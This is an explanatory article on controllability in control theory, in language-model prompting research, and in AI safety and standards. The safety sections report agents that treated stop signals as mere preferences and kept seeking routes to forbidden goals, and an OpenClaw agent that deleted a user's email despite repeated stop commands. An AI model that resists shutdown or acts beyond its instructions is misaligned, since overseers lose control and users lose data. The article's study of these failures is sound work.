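# What controllability means in control theory, language-model steering and AI safety

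## Three properties called controllability

Controllability is a term from control theory, the branch of engineering mathematics that studies how to steer machines, circuits and other changing systems with outside signals. There, a system is controllable if some signal can take it from any possible condition to any other. The word has since gained two other meanings. Researchers who study language models, the programs behind chatbots, use it for how far a prompt or other intervention can determine what a model writes. In AI safety and in technical standards for AI, a system is controllable if the people in charge can stop, override or redirect it while it runs.

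A piece of software can have one of these three properties without the others. Most of the vocabulary for comparing them comes from control theory, the oldest of the three fields.

### Systems, states and inputs

In a heated room, the system is the room and its radiator. An input is anything that can be set from outside the system, here the heat going into the radiator. The controller is the person or device that sets the input, here a thermostat. The output is what an observer can measure, such as the reading on a thermometer. The thermostat compares that reading with the temperature set on its dial and turns the heat on or off. A loop like this, in which the output helps determine the next input, is called feedback.

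*Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) describes a system's state as the least one must know about its past to work out how that past affects its future. For example, suppose two rooms are both at 19 degrees, but one has a hot radiator and the other a cold one. If the heating is turned off in both, the room with the hot radiator will keep warming for a while. The state must therefore include the radiator's temperature as well as the room's.

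The reachable set contains all the states or outputs that some permitted input can produce from a given starting state. A radiator can only add heat, so when it is 5 degrees outside, no thermostat setting will bring a 19-degree room down to 2 degrees, and 2 degrees lies outside the reachable set. State controllability, which is Kalman's property, requires that every state be reachable from every other state in finite time. For linear systems, where the effects of separate inputs add up, Kalman's rank test shows whether a system has this property by a calculation on its equations.

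This property is demanding in that it covers every pair of states, but it is weak in other ways. A suitable input must exist, but nobody has to know what it is, and the system does not have to stay at the target after reaching it. Kalman also pointed out that controllability does not depend on how the outputs are formed. A broken thermometer makes a thermostat work much worse, but the room remains exactly as controllable. A separate property, observability, concerns whether an observer can work out the state from the inputs and outputs over time.

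### Language models and agents

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A surrounding program picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks a model to book a flight to Boston, and the model's one-line reply takes eleven passes through this loop. The prompt is the text that someone supplies to start the model. The context window is the largest number of tokens that the model can take into account at once.

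During each pass, the tokens go through a stack of layers, and every layer produces a large grid of numbers called activations. Activations change as the model runs, while the weights, the billion to a trillion numbers set by training, stay the same from one reply to the next. Amo Alonso and Pavone illustrate the difference with a model that has just written "after": at the eighth layer the activations don't yet indicate any particular continuation, but by the twenty-fourth they point almost conclusively to "noon". Activation steering means changing activations while the model runs in order to change what it writes.

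An agent is a language model inside a program that lets its output trigger actions in other software. The model writes a request in an agreed format to a tool, such as a mail server. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the model's context, and the model runs again. Amo Alonso and Pavone treat such an agent as nested systems, each with its own state. The activations change from layer to layer, the partial reply grows token by token, and the context changes with each exchange between the agent and the world. They add that the outermost loop runs through an environment that nobody has fully modelled and that the agent only partly observes.

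The controller also differs between settings. Amo Alonso and Pavone count a person chatting with a model as trying to control the model, and a model operating software as trying to control the software.

Suppose a firm gives a language model agent access to its shared mailbox, which anyone can write to. The agent opens incoming mail, drafts replies, sends them through the mail server, and keeps a file of notes on regular customers. The office manager can write to the agent in a chat window and has an administrator's account on the computer that runs it. This example includes both relations, because the manager controls the agent and the agent controls the mailbox.

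### Three questions about the mail agent

In control theory, an agent is controllable if some input can bring it to any state. By Kalman's criterion, the state includes everything from the past that affects what the agent will do next, including the text in its context, the notes file, the contents of the mailbox and any request still in progress. If the mail server keeps a permanent log that the agent can consult, the agent stops being controllable in this sense once it sends a message, because no input can make the log empty again.

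Even the language model by itself can't be brought into every possible state, at least as *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) defines the state. The paper takes the state to be the whole sequence of tokens so far. At each step the controller either adds a token or lets the model add one, and neither can delete anything, so a sequence that begins "Dear Sir" can never become one that begins "Dear Madam". The firm could change this by permitting more kinds of input, for instance by letting the manager wipe the context and load a different one. It probably has little reason to care, since nobody needs a mail agent that can reach every possible state.

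Output controllability is the ability to bring a system's output, rather than its full state, to any chosen value. For the agent, this means that some prompt can make it write any given text. Bhargava and colleagues call a language model output controllable if, from every starting text, every possible output can be reached with some input. They exclude the trivial case in which the controller types the output itself. *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto and colleagues, 2023) uses a weaker condition, which requires only that every meaningful sentence have some prompt from which the model reaches it almost surely.

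Getting the mail agent to write "Your refund is on its way" should be easy, since a request for exactly those words will usually work. Being able to get every possible text from it is much harder, if only because there are far more long texts than short prompts to select them. The starting prompt also matters. *GenCtrl* (2026), a toolkit for estimating these properties, distinguishes reachability, which concerns what a model can produce from one given starting prompt, from controllability, which has to hold across starting prompts. A request that works in an empty context may fail after forty messages from an angry customer. For that reason, much practical research measures steerability, which is how strongly and reliably an intervention shifts a model's behaviour towards a requested result.

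Human controllability here means whether the manager can halt the agent before a wrong message leaves, which depends on timing. If the agent needs three seconds to send a finished draft and the manager needs twenty to notice a mistake and press a stop button, the message leaves before the manager can stop it. If the mail server holds all outgoing mail for a minute, the manager has about forty seconds to spare. The hold changes nothing inside the model, so the same prompts produce the same texts as before. The agent's output controllability is therefore unchanged, while its human controllability has gone from absent to fairly good.

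The reverse is also possible. If the firm removed the hold and restricted the agent to a dozen approved replies, hardly any text would be reachable, but the manager still could not stop the agent from sending a customer the wrong reply.

The effect of a stop signal also depends on where it arrives. If the manager types "stop" in the chat window, the word becomes one more token in the context and its effect depends on what the model computes next, whereas ending the process from the administrator's account does not depend on the model. In *AI Safety Requires Effective Controllability*, Li, Feng and Sun (2026) tested similar cases on agents built with OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent program, and found that the agents often treated stop signals as preferences voiced in a conversation. An agent would acknowledge a restriction and then keep looking for another route to the forbidden goal.

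In February 2026, something close to the office example happened to Summer Yue, whose job as a director of alignment at Meta is to make AI systems behave as people intend. She had connected an OpenClaw agent to her email. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent program shortens its history because the context window is full. Yue said her instruction was lost in the process.

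The agent then began working through her mail. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), repeated commands to stop did not work. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes a post by Yue: "I couldn't stop it from my phone." She ran to the computer that hosted the agent and killed its processes there. Windows Central reports that the agent deleted hundreds of messages, while the database entry describes only an attempt to delete them.

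This account comes from Yue's own posts, including her conclusion that the agent had lost the instruction. She had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but said she had not worked out whether she had missed one. Whatever the cause, commands sent as messages failed to stop the agent, while a command to the operating system in the same incident succeeded, though late. The instruction had also held in earlier weeks, when the agent started with a small inbox, but it failed from a different starting condition.

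### The three meanings side by side

The table shows what each field means by controllability. The language-model row describes the strict form of output controllability. A steerability study would replace "every text" with a particular kind of change and report how often that change occurs.

| Meaning | What is controlled | Who controls | Target | Starting conditions covered | What counts as evidence |
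|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State controllability (control theory) | The full state of a system, as a mathematical model describes it | Whoever or whatever sets the input | Every state, in finite time | Every state | A proof from the system's equations |
| Output controllability (language models) | The text that a model produces | Whoever can write the prompt or make another permitted intervention | Every text, or every text in a chosen class | Every starting text; a single one for reachability | Proofs about simplified models; for real ones, searches for prompts and estimates from samples |
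| Human controllability (AI safety and standards) | A running AI system and its actions | Authorised people, or another agent acting from outside the system | A stop, override, change of course or restriction, in time to matter | The conditions of actual use, including faults and conflicting instructions | Trials of the intervention on the working system, and records of incidents |

The three properties differ most in whether the controller needs permission, which the column on who controls doesn't show. Control theorists and most language-model researchers define their properties without reference to permission. A stranger who emails the office puts text into the agent's context much as the manager does. If that text can dictate the reply, the agent becomes more controllable in the language-model sense but less controllable in the safety sense. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial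 intelligence systems* (2024), a specification from two international standards bodies, includes authorisation in its definition of a controller and requires the system to show its state to the controller and carry out the controller's instructions.

Evidence for one kind of controllability does not easily serve as evidence for another either. Finding a prompt that produces a certain sentence proves that the sentence is reachable, but failing to find one proves very little, because nobody may have tried the right prompt. *GenCtrl* therefore estimates from samples and bounds the probability that its estimates are badly off. A shutdown drill shows that the stop worked on that day and under that load, but the result may not hold under other conditions, as Yue's test inbox illustrates.

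A fourth term, corrigibility, is closely related to human controllability and means an agent's disposition to accept correction and shutdown, even where it has an incentive to resist them. This disposition is distinct from external means of imposing correction or shutdown, and an agent can be corrigible without having a working off switch, or the reverse. The notion goes back to a paper that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, announced in *New paper* (2014). *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists requirements for corrigibility beyond stopping on request, including non-deception and the repair and preservation of safety measures.

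Ideas already pass between these fields. The ISO/IEC specification is built around two concepts from control engineering, observing a system's state and causing it to change. Amo Alonso and Pavone hope to use control theory to obtain guarantees about generative models. They informally define controllable AI as AI that reliably shows specified acceptable behaviour and avoids undesirable behaviour, which doesn't exactly match any of the rows above. Because theorems, prompt searches and shutdown trials are all said to be about controllability, people can easily apply a conclusion about one property to another without justifying it. For example, a proof that for any sentence, some prompt will produce it might reassure or alarm the office manager, depending on who gets to write the prompt, and she would still need to find out whether the stop button works in time.

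## Controllability and observability in control theory

For a small linear system, it is possible to check by hand whether the system is controllable in Kalman's sense. A similar calculation shows whether the system is observable, meaning that its state can be worked out from measurements, and a slightly longer one gives the size of the inputs needed for a manoeuvre.

In *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960), the engineer Rudolf Kalman called a state controllable if some input takes the system from that state to zero in finite time. Some textbooks call this condition null controllability. Sontag's *Mathematical Control Theory* (1998), a standard text, uses a stronger definition, which requires that for any two states, some input takes the system from the first to the second. The two definitions agree for the systems Kalman was mostly concerned with, in which one can always compute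 the previous state from the present one.

### The rank test

Control theorists usually write a linear system that moves in steps as a pair of equations:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

y(t) = Cx(t)

Here x(t) is the state at step t, a list of n numbers. The input is u(t) and the output is y(t). A, B and C are matrices (tables of numbers). A describes how the state changes by itself in one step, B describes where the input enters, and C describes what the instruments measure.

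Applying the first equation twice gives the state after two steps:

x(2) = A²x(0) + ABu(0) + Bu(1)

The term A²x(0) is where the system would drift with no input. The controller can't change that term, but can add to it any combination of the columns of B and AB. After n steps, the available columns are those of B, AB and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B. If they point in n independent directions, then for any target, some combination of them equals the difference between that target and the drift. If they don't, there is a direction in which no input ever moves the system. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its columns, so the system is controllable exactly when the matrix [B, AB, ..., Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n.

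Taking more than n steps doesn't make any more states reachable. Once a step adds no new direction, multiplying by A again only produces combinations of the old ones, and there are only n independent directions. Sontag proves that the same test works for systems that change continuously, a result he calls "at first sight remarkable".

A cart on a straight track has position and velocity as its state. In each step the position grows by the velocity, and the velocity stays the same unless something pushes the cart. A therefore has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). If the input is a push that changes the velocity, B is (0, 1) and AB is (1, 1). These vectors point in different directions, so the rank is 2 and the cart is controllable.

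To move the cart from rest at 0 to rest at 5, the controller can use the inputs 5 and then -5. After the first push the cart is still at 0 but has velocity 5. During the next step it rolls to 5, and the second push cancels its velocity.

The controller can work out these pushes as it goes, using the feedback rule "push by 5, minus the position, minus twice the velocity". This rule brings the cart to rest at 5 in at most two steps from any starting state. Kalman proved in 1960 that a single-input system of this kind has such a rule, taking at most n steps, if and only if it is controllable. He traced the idea to a 1954 remark that digital controllers could bring a machine's error to exactly zero in finite time. The remark was right in the usual cases, but nobody could prove it rigorously at the time.

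If the input instead acts only on position, as if someone could slide the cart along the track without changing its speed, then B and AB are both (1, 0) and the rank is 1. The cart keeps its initial velocity forever, so it is not state controllable. But the controller can still put it at any position one step later, so the cart is output controllable if position is the output. Sontag gives the test for output controllability, which requires the matrix [CB, CAB, ..., CAⁿ⁻¹B] to have rank equal to the number of outputs.

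Even when the cart is fully controllable, the controller can hold it only in states with zero velocity. For example, the inputs 5 and -4 take the cart from rest at position 0 to the state (5, 1), which means position 5 and velocity 1. One step later it will be at position 6 whatever the controller does, because a push changes the velocity first and the position only in the following step.

### Observability and duality

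With no input, the successive outputs are Cx(0), CAx(0), CA²x(0), and so on. If there are inputs, an observer who knows them can subtract their effects. Each output then gives an equation for the unknown starting state x(0). The system is observable if these equations have a single solution, which happens exactly when the matrix formed by stacking C, CA, ..., CAⁿ⁻¹ has n linearly independent rows.

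If the instruments measure the cart's position, C is (1, 0) and CA is (1, 1), so the rank is 2. Readings of 3 and then 5 imply that the cart started at position 3 with velocity 2. If the instruments measure only velocity, C and CA are both (0, 1) and the rank is 1, so even perfect readings over the whole trip can't determine where the cart started.

The cart is therefore controllable but not observable when the input pushes on its velocity and the only sensor is a speedometer. Some inputs would bring it to rest at position 5, but the controller can't compute them without the cart's current position.

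Kalman called the relationship between the two tests the Principle of Duality. Every linear system has a dual, formed by swapping the rows and columns of A, exchanging the roles of inputs and outputs, and reversing the direction of time. A system is controllable exactly when its dual is observable. For the cart with a push on velocity, the dual is a cart whose instruments measure position, with the two state variables listed in the opposite order. The cart with an input on position alone is uncontrollable, and it corresponds to the cart with only a speedometer, which is unobservable.

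Duality turns any theorem about controllability into one about observability, and vice versa. Kalman found it while working on how to separate signals from noise, and used it to restate that problem as a control problem. But duality relates the controllability of a system to the observability of its dual, so it doesn't imply that a controllable system is itself observable.

### Parts beyond the controller's reach

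When a system fails either test, usually only part of it is uncontrollable or unobservable. Kalman proved in 1963 that a suitable choice of coordinates divides any linear system into four parts, some of which may be empty: one both controllable and observable, one only controllable, one only observable, and one neither. This division is now called the Kalman decomposition. If the system starts at rest, the relation between its inputs and outputs depends only on the part that is both controllable and observable, so an experimenter who feeds in signals and records the responses can identify only that part.

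Kalman illustrated this with a small electrical circuit containing a coil and a capacitor. When their values match in a certain way and the circuit starts at rest, its current always equals the applied voltage, as it would in a plain resistor. The voltage changes one combination of the coil's magnetic flux and the capacitor's charge, but that combination never affects the current. A second combination does affect the current, but the voltage cannot change it.

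If two identical rooms have radiators that share one valve, the controller can raise or lower both temperatures together, but the valve cannot affect any difference between them. Kalman made the same point in 1960 with two identical components that share an input. More generally, Sontag's criterion is that a system with one input and a diagonal matrix A is controllable exactly when the diagonal entries of A all differ and no entry of B is zero.

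A system is stabilisable if its uncontrollable part dies away by itself, so that some feedback rule can eventually bring the whole system to rest. The two rooms are uncontrollable but stabilisable, because the difference in temperature fades by itself. The cart with an input on position alone is not stabilisable, since its velocity neither responds to the input nor decays.

Stabilisability also explains why an old method of stabilising machines failed. Engineers sometimes added a device whose equations cancelled the machine's unstable term. Friedland, in *Controllability and Observability*, writes that Kalman introduced the concepts of controllability and observability in the mid-1950s to explain why this method fails even if the cancellation is perfect. The unstable term disappears from the formula relating input to output, but the motion keeps growing inside the machine, where the controller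 can no longer influence it or the instruments can no longer detect it. Gilbert (1963), in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, attributed many wrong stability analyses to similarly neglecting part of a system's response.

### How much effort control takes

The rank test only determines whether a system is controllable, and a controllable system may still need impractically large inputs to reach some states. Let A have 1 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and let B be (1, 0.001). The diagonal entries differ and neither entry of B is zero, so the system is controllable. Starting from zero, the controller can reach the state (1, 0) in two steps with the inputs 2 and -1. Reaching (0, 1), which is just as far away, in two steps takes the inputs -2000 and 2000, and the system passes through the state (-2000, -2) on the way.

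The input barely affects the second coordinate. An input large enough to move it also pushes the first coordinate far away, and another huge input has to bring the first coordinate back.

The controllability Gramian measures this effort. For two steps it is the matrix W = BBᵀ + (AB)(AB)ᵀ, where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns, and each further step adds another term of the same kind. If effort is the sum of the squared inputs, the least effort needed to move the system from zero to a target z is zᵀW⁻¹z. In the example, this is 5 for (1, 0) and 8,000,000 for (0, 1).

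W has an inverse exactly when the system passes the rank test for that number of steps, so the Gramian also gives the yes/no answer. Its eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks its principal directions, show how the effort varies with direction. The hardest target at distance 1 takes an effort of 1 divided by the smallest eigenvalue. Here the smallest eigenvalue is about 0.000000125 and the largest is about 2.

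Allowing more time usually reduces the effort needed. Moving the cart to 5 takes an effort of 50 in two steps but only 12.5 in three, with the inputs 2.5, 0 and -2.5. In the diagonal example, ten steps reduce the effort of reaching (0, 1) from 8 million to about 1.07 million, but no number of steps brings it below 750,000. An exercise in Sontag on a continuously moving version of the cart implies that, for short manoeuvres, halving the time multiplies the worst-case effort by roughly eight.

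Kalman ended his 1960 paper by asking whether controllability and observability could be treated "as numeric quantities rather than just abstract properties". Sontag warns that a system whose Gramian is barely invertible is not controllable "in a practical sense", because controlling it tends to take enormous inputs. He adds that a computer can't reliably test whether a system is controllable, since rounding errors will make a determinant that should be zero come out slightly nonzero.

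### An earlier borrowing: the brain

Brain researchers took up the term controllability before language-model researchers did, by way of network science, and soon ran into this problem. In *Controllability of complex networks* (2011), Liu, Slotine and Barabási studied which nodes of a large network must receive an input for the whole network to be controllable. Their yes/no criterion did not measure how hard the network would be to control.

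In *Controllability of structural brain networks*, Gu, Pasqualetti and colleagues (2015) tried to measure that difficulty in the human brain. They scanned eight healthy adults three times each with a method that traces bundles of nerve fibres, divided each brain into 234 regions, and used the number of traced fibres between two regions as the strength of their connection. The state in their linear model is the level of activity in every region. They then computed the Gramian for an input acting on a single region.

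Its smallest eigenvalue averaged 2.5 × 10⁻²³, while the largest was always at least 1. Gu and colleagues concluded that the brain is "theoretically controllable" from a single region, because the smallest eigenvalue was consistently above zero, but that it is extremely hard to control that way in practice. With an eigenvalue of that size, reaching the hardest target at distance 1 takes an effort of about 4 × 10²² in the model's units, compared with at most 1 for the easiest.

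In *Warnings and Caveats in Brain Controllability* (2017), Tu and colleagues repeated the analysis on four public datasets and disputed the conclusion. They found that the Gramian could not be inverted for any single region, so they argued that nobody could use it to assess whether one region controls the whole brain.

Sontag's warning about rounding applies to both sides here. Ordinary computer arithmetic carries about sixteen significant digits, so a computed value near 10⁻²³ beside another near 1 may be only rounding error. Gu and colleagues reported that the values did not reproduce between scanning sessions, although their approximate order of magnitude did. But a matrix that a computer cannot invert may still have an inverse, so the failure to invert it doesn't prove that the brain model is uncontrollable.

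Another argument for controllability doesn't depend on computing the Gramian. Gu and colleagues had noted that a network can be controllable from any single node for almost every choice of connection strengths, although symmetries or other constraints can prevent this. Pasqualetti and colleagues answered the critics in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2019. The critics were not satisfied and responded with *Brain Controllability: not a slam dunk yet* (2019).

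Later work mostly supports Gu and colleagues on the mathematics and their critics on usefulness. *Low-dimensional controllability of brain networks* (2025) describes the smallest-eigenvalue measure as mathematically correct but of little practical value when the inputs act on far fewer regions than they are meant to control. *Controlling target brain regions by optimal selection of input nodes* (2024) reports limited success in using the framework to predict the results of brain stimulation, the kind of control that matters to doctors.

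The dispute also involved two other measures that researchers still use. Average controllability is meant to identify regions that can move the brain to many states with little effort, while modal controllability is meant to identify regions that can move it to hard-to-reach states. Gu and colleagues found that average controllability rose with the total strength of a region's connections (a correlation of 0.91) and that modal controllability fell with it (-0.99). They found nearly the same correlations in 85 other people and in macaques, and took this as evidence that strongly and weakly connected regions have different roles in control.

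Correlations this strong are somewhat suspicious. *Metabolic syndrome severity and the energetic cost of brain network transitions*, a more recent study, gives the formula for modal controllability. For a network whose connections run equally in both directions, as these do, the formula simplifies to 1 minus the sum of the squared strengths of a region's connections. Average controllability is 1 plus the same sum, plus further positive terms. A strongly connected region will therefore tend to have high average controllability and low modal controllability in any such network, not only in brain networks.

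The names of the measures probably made the results look more informative than they were. Neuroscientists already used "cognitive control" for abilities such as suppressing an inappropriate response. Gu and colleagues explicitly distinguished this from "network control" and acknowledged that the relation between the two was still unclear. But they also suggested that network controllability might be a mechanism of cognitive control, partly because many regions with high modal controllability lie in the brain's cognitive control systems. To connect the two, they had to liken the energy of an input in the model to a person's mental effort, a comparison that neither the rank test nor the Gramian supports.

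### What the theorems assume

These results hold for a known linear model with fixed dynamics, a single controller and inputs of unlimited size. Real systems often violate several of these conditions.

The calculations require A and B, which in practice must first be determined. In the printed discussion of Kalman's 1960 paper, a British participant, J. Bray, said that for systems with 40 to 100 state variables the difficulty was designing experiments to determine the coefficients. An error in the model can make planned inputs miss their target without changing the rank. If each push has only 80 per cent of its expected effect on the cart, the rank is still 2, but the inputs 5 and -5 leave the cart at rest at position 4 instead of 5. The feedback rule works better because it responds to the cart's actual position. It overshoots, but from the fifth step on it keeps the cart within a tenth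 of a unit of position 5.

Linearity is a serious restriction too. L. I. Rozonoer, a Soviet participant in the same discussion, objected that controllability and observability were precise concepts only for systems of a specific type, and Kalman conceded that the paper mattered only for linear ones. Sontag says controllability is far harder to characterise for nonlinear systems. If a linear approximation near a particular state is controllable, the nonlinear system is controllable locally. Gu and colleagues relied on this result to defend their model of the brain, but it does not show whether the system is controllable further from that state.

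Fixed dynamics matter because a system whose dynamics change can pass the rank test at every moment without being controllable. Sontag gives an example with two state variables in which the direction of the input rotates over time. Applying the rank test to the system frozen at any instant gives rank 2, which is full rank. But the system's own motion rotates the effects of earlier inputs at the same rate, so they always line up with the effect of the latest input. The states reachable from zero at any given moment therefore all lie on a single line, which rotates over time.

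Controllability also depends on when the controller can act. A pendulum making small swings is controllable if the controller can vary the force freely. But if the controller must hold the force constant for exactly one full swing at a time, the force adds energy to the pendulum during part of the swing and removes the same amount during the rest, and the pendulum ends each swing in the state it started in. Kalman worked out in 1960 which intervals between inputs cause this loss of controllability.

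The theorems allow many inputs but assume that one controller chooses them all. If a second person answers every push on the cart with an equal and opposite push, a cart at rest never moves, even though its controllability matrix still has rank 2. Kalman's definition requires that a suitable input exist and assumes that nobody else is counteracting it. He left even the milder case of random disturbances largely to future research.

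Finally, the rank test assumes that inputs can be arbitrarily large. With such inputs, a controllable system that changes continuously can be driven to any state in an arbitrarily short time, which Sontag points out can never happen in a physical system. If each push on the cart is limited to 1 in either direction, moving it from rest at 0 to rest at 5 takes five steps instead of two.

For other systems, a limit on the inputs makes some states unreachable. Sontag proves that a bounded input can take a continuously changing linear system from zero to every state only if the system passes the rank test and no part of it decays by itself. A decaying part returns toward zero faster the further it is from zero, so beyond some point a limited input can't push it any further. In the diagonal example, the second coordinate decays by half at every step. With inputs no larger than 1, it can never get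 above 0.002, so the state (0, 1) is unreachable even though the system is controllable by the rank test.

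## Which outputs can a prompt produce?

Kalman's rank test applies to linear systems whose state is a fixed-length list of numbers. A language model isn't linear, and its state is a piece of text. But defining a reachable set requires only a set of states, a set of inputs and a rule for getting from one state to the next, and a language model has all three.

In 2023 two teams used controllability to study what a prompt can make a model write, and their conclusions seem at first to conflict. Soatto and colleagues concluded in *Taming AI Bots* that a user can steer a well-trained chatbot to any meaning. Bhargava and colleagues searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that would make a model produce one randomly chosen token, and failed more than half the time.

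### Text as a state

Given the same tokens, a language model computes the same probabilities, whatever it processed before. The text so far fits Kalman's description of a state because nothing else about the past affects what the model will write.

Bhargava and colleagues let the text grow without limit, whereas Soatto and colleagues use a sliding window of fixed length. When a new token enters the window, the oldest drops out, so a four-token window containing "the cat sat on" might next contain "cat sat on the".

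A sliding window, unlike a growing text, can return to an earlier state. It would be trivially controllable if the user could type without interruption, because the user's text would eventually replace everything in it.

Control is difficult only because the model also generates tokens. *Toward a Control Theory of LLMs*, a blog post on Bhargava and colleagues' paper, lists this among the differences from ordinary control systems. A push on a cart and the cart's own motion act in the same step, whereas each token comes from either the controller or the model. Soatto and colleagues simplify conversation by having the user and the model take turns adding one token each.

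In Amo Alonso and Pavone's account, the state grows when a model writes token by token but stays the same size when a model refines a whole draft over several passes. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) replaces the growing state with the activations at one layer for the last token written. These activations are easier to analyse, but two conversations could produce nearly the same ones and still continue differently, so by Kalman's criterion they are only part of the state.

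Mamba, a different type of language model, compresses all earlier text into a hidden state of fixed size. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) presents Kalman's rank condition as background but introduces another measure for Mamba, the Influence Score, which is practical to compute and approximates controllability weighted by observability. The rank test would be unreliable for Mamba because the model's matrices depend on the incoming token and so change at every step. Such a system can pass the test at every moment without being controllable, as in Sontag's example with a rotating input. Even full control of the hidden state would not guarantee control of the text.

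### Reaching any meaning

Programs usually choose each token at random, according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens more or less common. At a high enough temperature, every sequence has some chance of appearing, so saying that a text is reachable with positive probability means little. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens and a window of 1,000, there are 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, nearly all of them gibberish.

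Soatto and colleagues therefore restrict the targets to meaningful text, and require that some prompt lead to each target almost surely, meaning with probability close to 1. They define a meaning as a set of complete sentences that a classifier treats as equivalent. "The shop is shut" and "We closed at five" could have the same meaning, although they share no words. The classifier learns from human judgements, so which sentences share a meaning depends on whose judgements it learns from. A sentence is meaningful if someone could assemble it from pieces of text found on the internet. The paper doesn't specify the size of the pieces, except that they must be longer than a single token, since any sequence can be assembled from single tokens.

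The prompt is a single token at first. Later in the paper, the user can supply part of a sentence or take turns in a conversation.

To apply this to real systems, Soatto and colleagues introduce the "well-trained" model, which they describe as generating all meaningful sentences with high probability and gibberish with low probability. Their formal definition is much weaker, requiring only that every sentence the model produces with probability above some threshold be meaningful. A model that could write only "Good morning" would satisfy it. The paper's claim that a well-trained model can reach any meaningful sentence therefore depends on the informal description, not the formal definition.

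Two theorems about conversations follow. Suppose the user wants the last four tokens in the window to be a, b, c and d, where the model writes a and c and the user writes b and d. Just before the model writes c, the window ends in a and b, so there must be some earlier text that makes the model write c next. Since the user may want any tokens, this must hold for every choice of a, b and c. For example, if the window ends in "Merry Christ", some earlier text must make the model continue with "carburettor".

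This is Soatto and colleagues' necessary condition. In general, once the most recent tokens are fixed, the function from the older text to the model's next token must be surjective, meaning that some older text produces each possible next token. The proof follows the reasoning above.

Nobody can check the condition exhaustively on a large model. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) proves a related result, that transformers (the design behind most current language models) are almost always surjective as functions of their input vectors. But those vectors needn't correspond to real tokens, and according to the paper, its theorems don't directly cover prompts followed by token-by-token generation.

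The sufficient condition is far stronger. For control of the last four tokens, it requires the model's next token to be a bijective function of the third token from the end when the rest of the window is fixed. That is, each token in the vocabulary must be produced as the next token by exactly one choice of the third-from-last token. Real models almost certainly fail this condition. For example, replacing "of" in "The capital of France is" will rarely change the next word, let alone produce every word in the vocabulary.

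The proof also has a problem. Soatto and colleagues write it out for a window of six tokens, four of them to be controlled, and leave the general case to the reader. At one point they need to solve two equations for two unknown tokens. Their condition guarantees that each equation can be solved for one unknown once the other is known, but it doesn't guarantee a joint solution. For example, x + y = 3 and x + y = 5 can each be solved this way, but no x and y satisfy both.

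Such a clash can occur under the theorem's condition. For example, suppose the tokens are numbered and the model's next token is the sum of the second, fourth and sixth tokens in the window, wrapping round at the end of the vocabulary. This model satisfies the condition, but the two equations contradict each other for most targets. The user can still control the model's last four tokens in another way, so the example doesn't refute the theorem, but it does show that the printed proof is incomplete.

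To apply their theorems to actual chatbots, Soatto and colleagues postulate that a well-trained model's transition from one text to the next is surjective, and that between meanings it is effectively a bijection. They call this postulate the "most fragile element" of their analysis and say that the experiments needed to test it weren't feasible. The postulate concerns whole meanings, while the sufficient condition concerns a single token, and they don't derive one from the other.

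The paper's experiments test whether a language model can itself serve as the classifier that assigns meanings. On one dataset of paired answers, a small model called Alpaca-7B predicted which answer people preferred 68.9 per cent of the time, against 57.3 per cent for always giving the same reply. This is some evidence that the definition of meaning is workable, but not that prompts can reach every meaning. The paper's conclusion, and its warning that an adversary could exploit such control, therefore depend on the postulate.

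### Short prompts and single tokens

In a paper published in October 2023 and later revised, Bhargava and colleagues wanted a property that they could measure. They start with text that the controller can't change. *Toward a Control Theory of LLMs* explains that a chatbot's designer writes its standing instructions, while users and other software supply the rest. The researchers ask whether adding a prompt of at most k tokens can make the model produce a given output.

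"What's the Magic Word? A Control Theory of LLM Prompting" assumes greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, so each prompt has exactly one result. The paper proposes k-ε controllability in place of full output controllability, and defines it only for a chosen set of starting texts and target outputs. A model is k-ε controllable on that set if prompts of at most k tokens can produce the target output in all but a fraction ε of the cases.

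They also prove a theorem about self-attention, the part of a transformer in which tokens exchange information. A self-attention layer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. Its output at each position is a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens, with more weight on those the layer scores as relevant. When k control tokens are added to a fixed text, the output at a position in the fixed text is the sum of a contribution from the control tokens and one from the fixed text. If the fixed text's contribution is partly at right angles to the desired output, the control tokens have to cancel that part.

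The theorem gives a condition under which they can't. With the symbols simplified, the desired output is unreachable if, at any position in the fixed text,

s > kγ, where γ = exp(α) · V · M / g and α = Q · K · M · N / √d

The terms are as follows:

- s is the size of the right-angled part when the layer processes the fixed text alone.
- M is the largest permitted length of a control token's vector, and N is the length of the longest vector in the fixed text.
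- V is the most that the layer can stretch a vector when it computes what that token contributes to the average. A control token with all the weight could contribute at most V · M.
- Q and K are the largest stretches that the layer applies to two tokens before comparing them, and d is the number of entries it compares. Together with M and N they give α, an upper limit on the relevance score of a control token.
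- exp(α) is the largest weight that one control token can get before the layer scales the weights to add up to 1.
- g is the total weight, before the same scaling, of the tokens in the fixed text.

The bound comes from comparing shares of the weight. The control tokens get at most k · exp(α) out of a total of g + k · exp(α), and the fixed text gets the rest. If the control tokens' maximum contribution is smaller than the remaining orthogonal part, no choice of control tokens can cancel that part. Removing the common total from both sides of this inequality gives the formula.

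For example, if exp(α) is 2, V · M is 1 and g is 10, then γ is 0.2. If s is 1, no prompt of four tokens or fewer can produce the desired output. With five or more, the theorem no longer applies, but a suitable prompt may still not exist. The limit kγ is proportional to k, so the theorem can exclude fewer outputs as the prompt gets longer. *When control meets large language models*, a 2026 survey, still uses this bound and the accompanying definitions.

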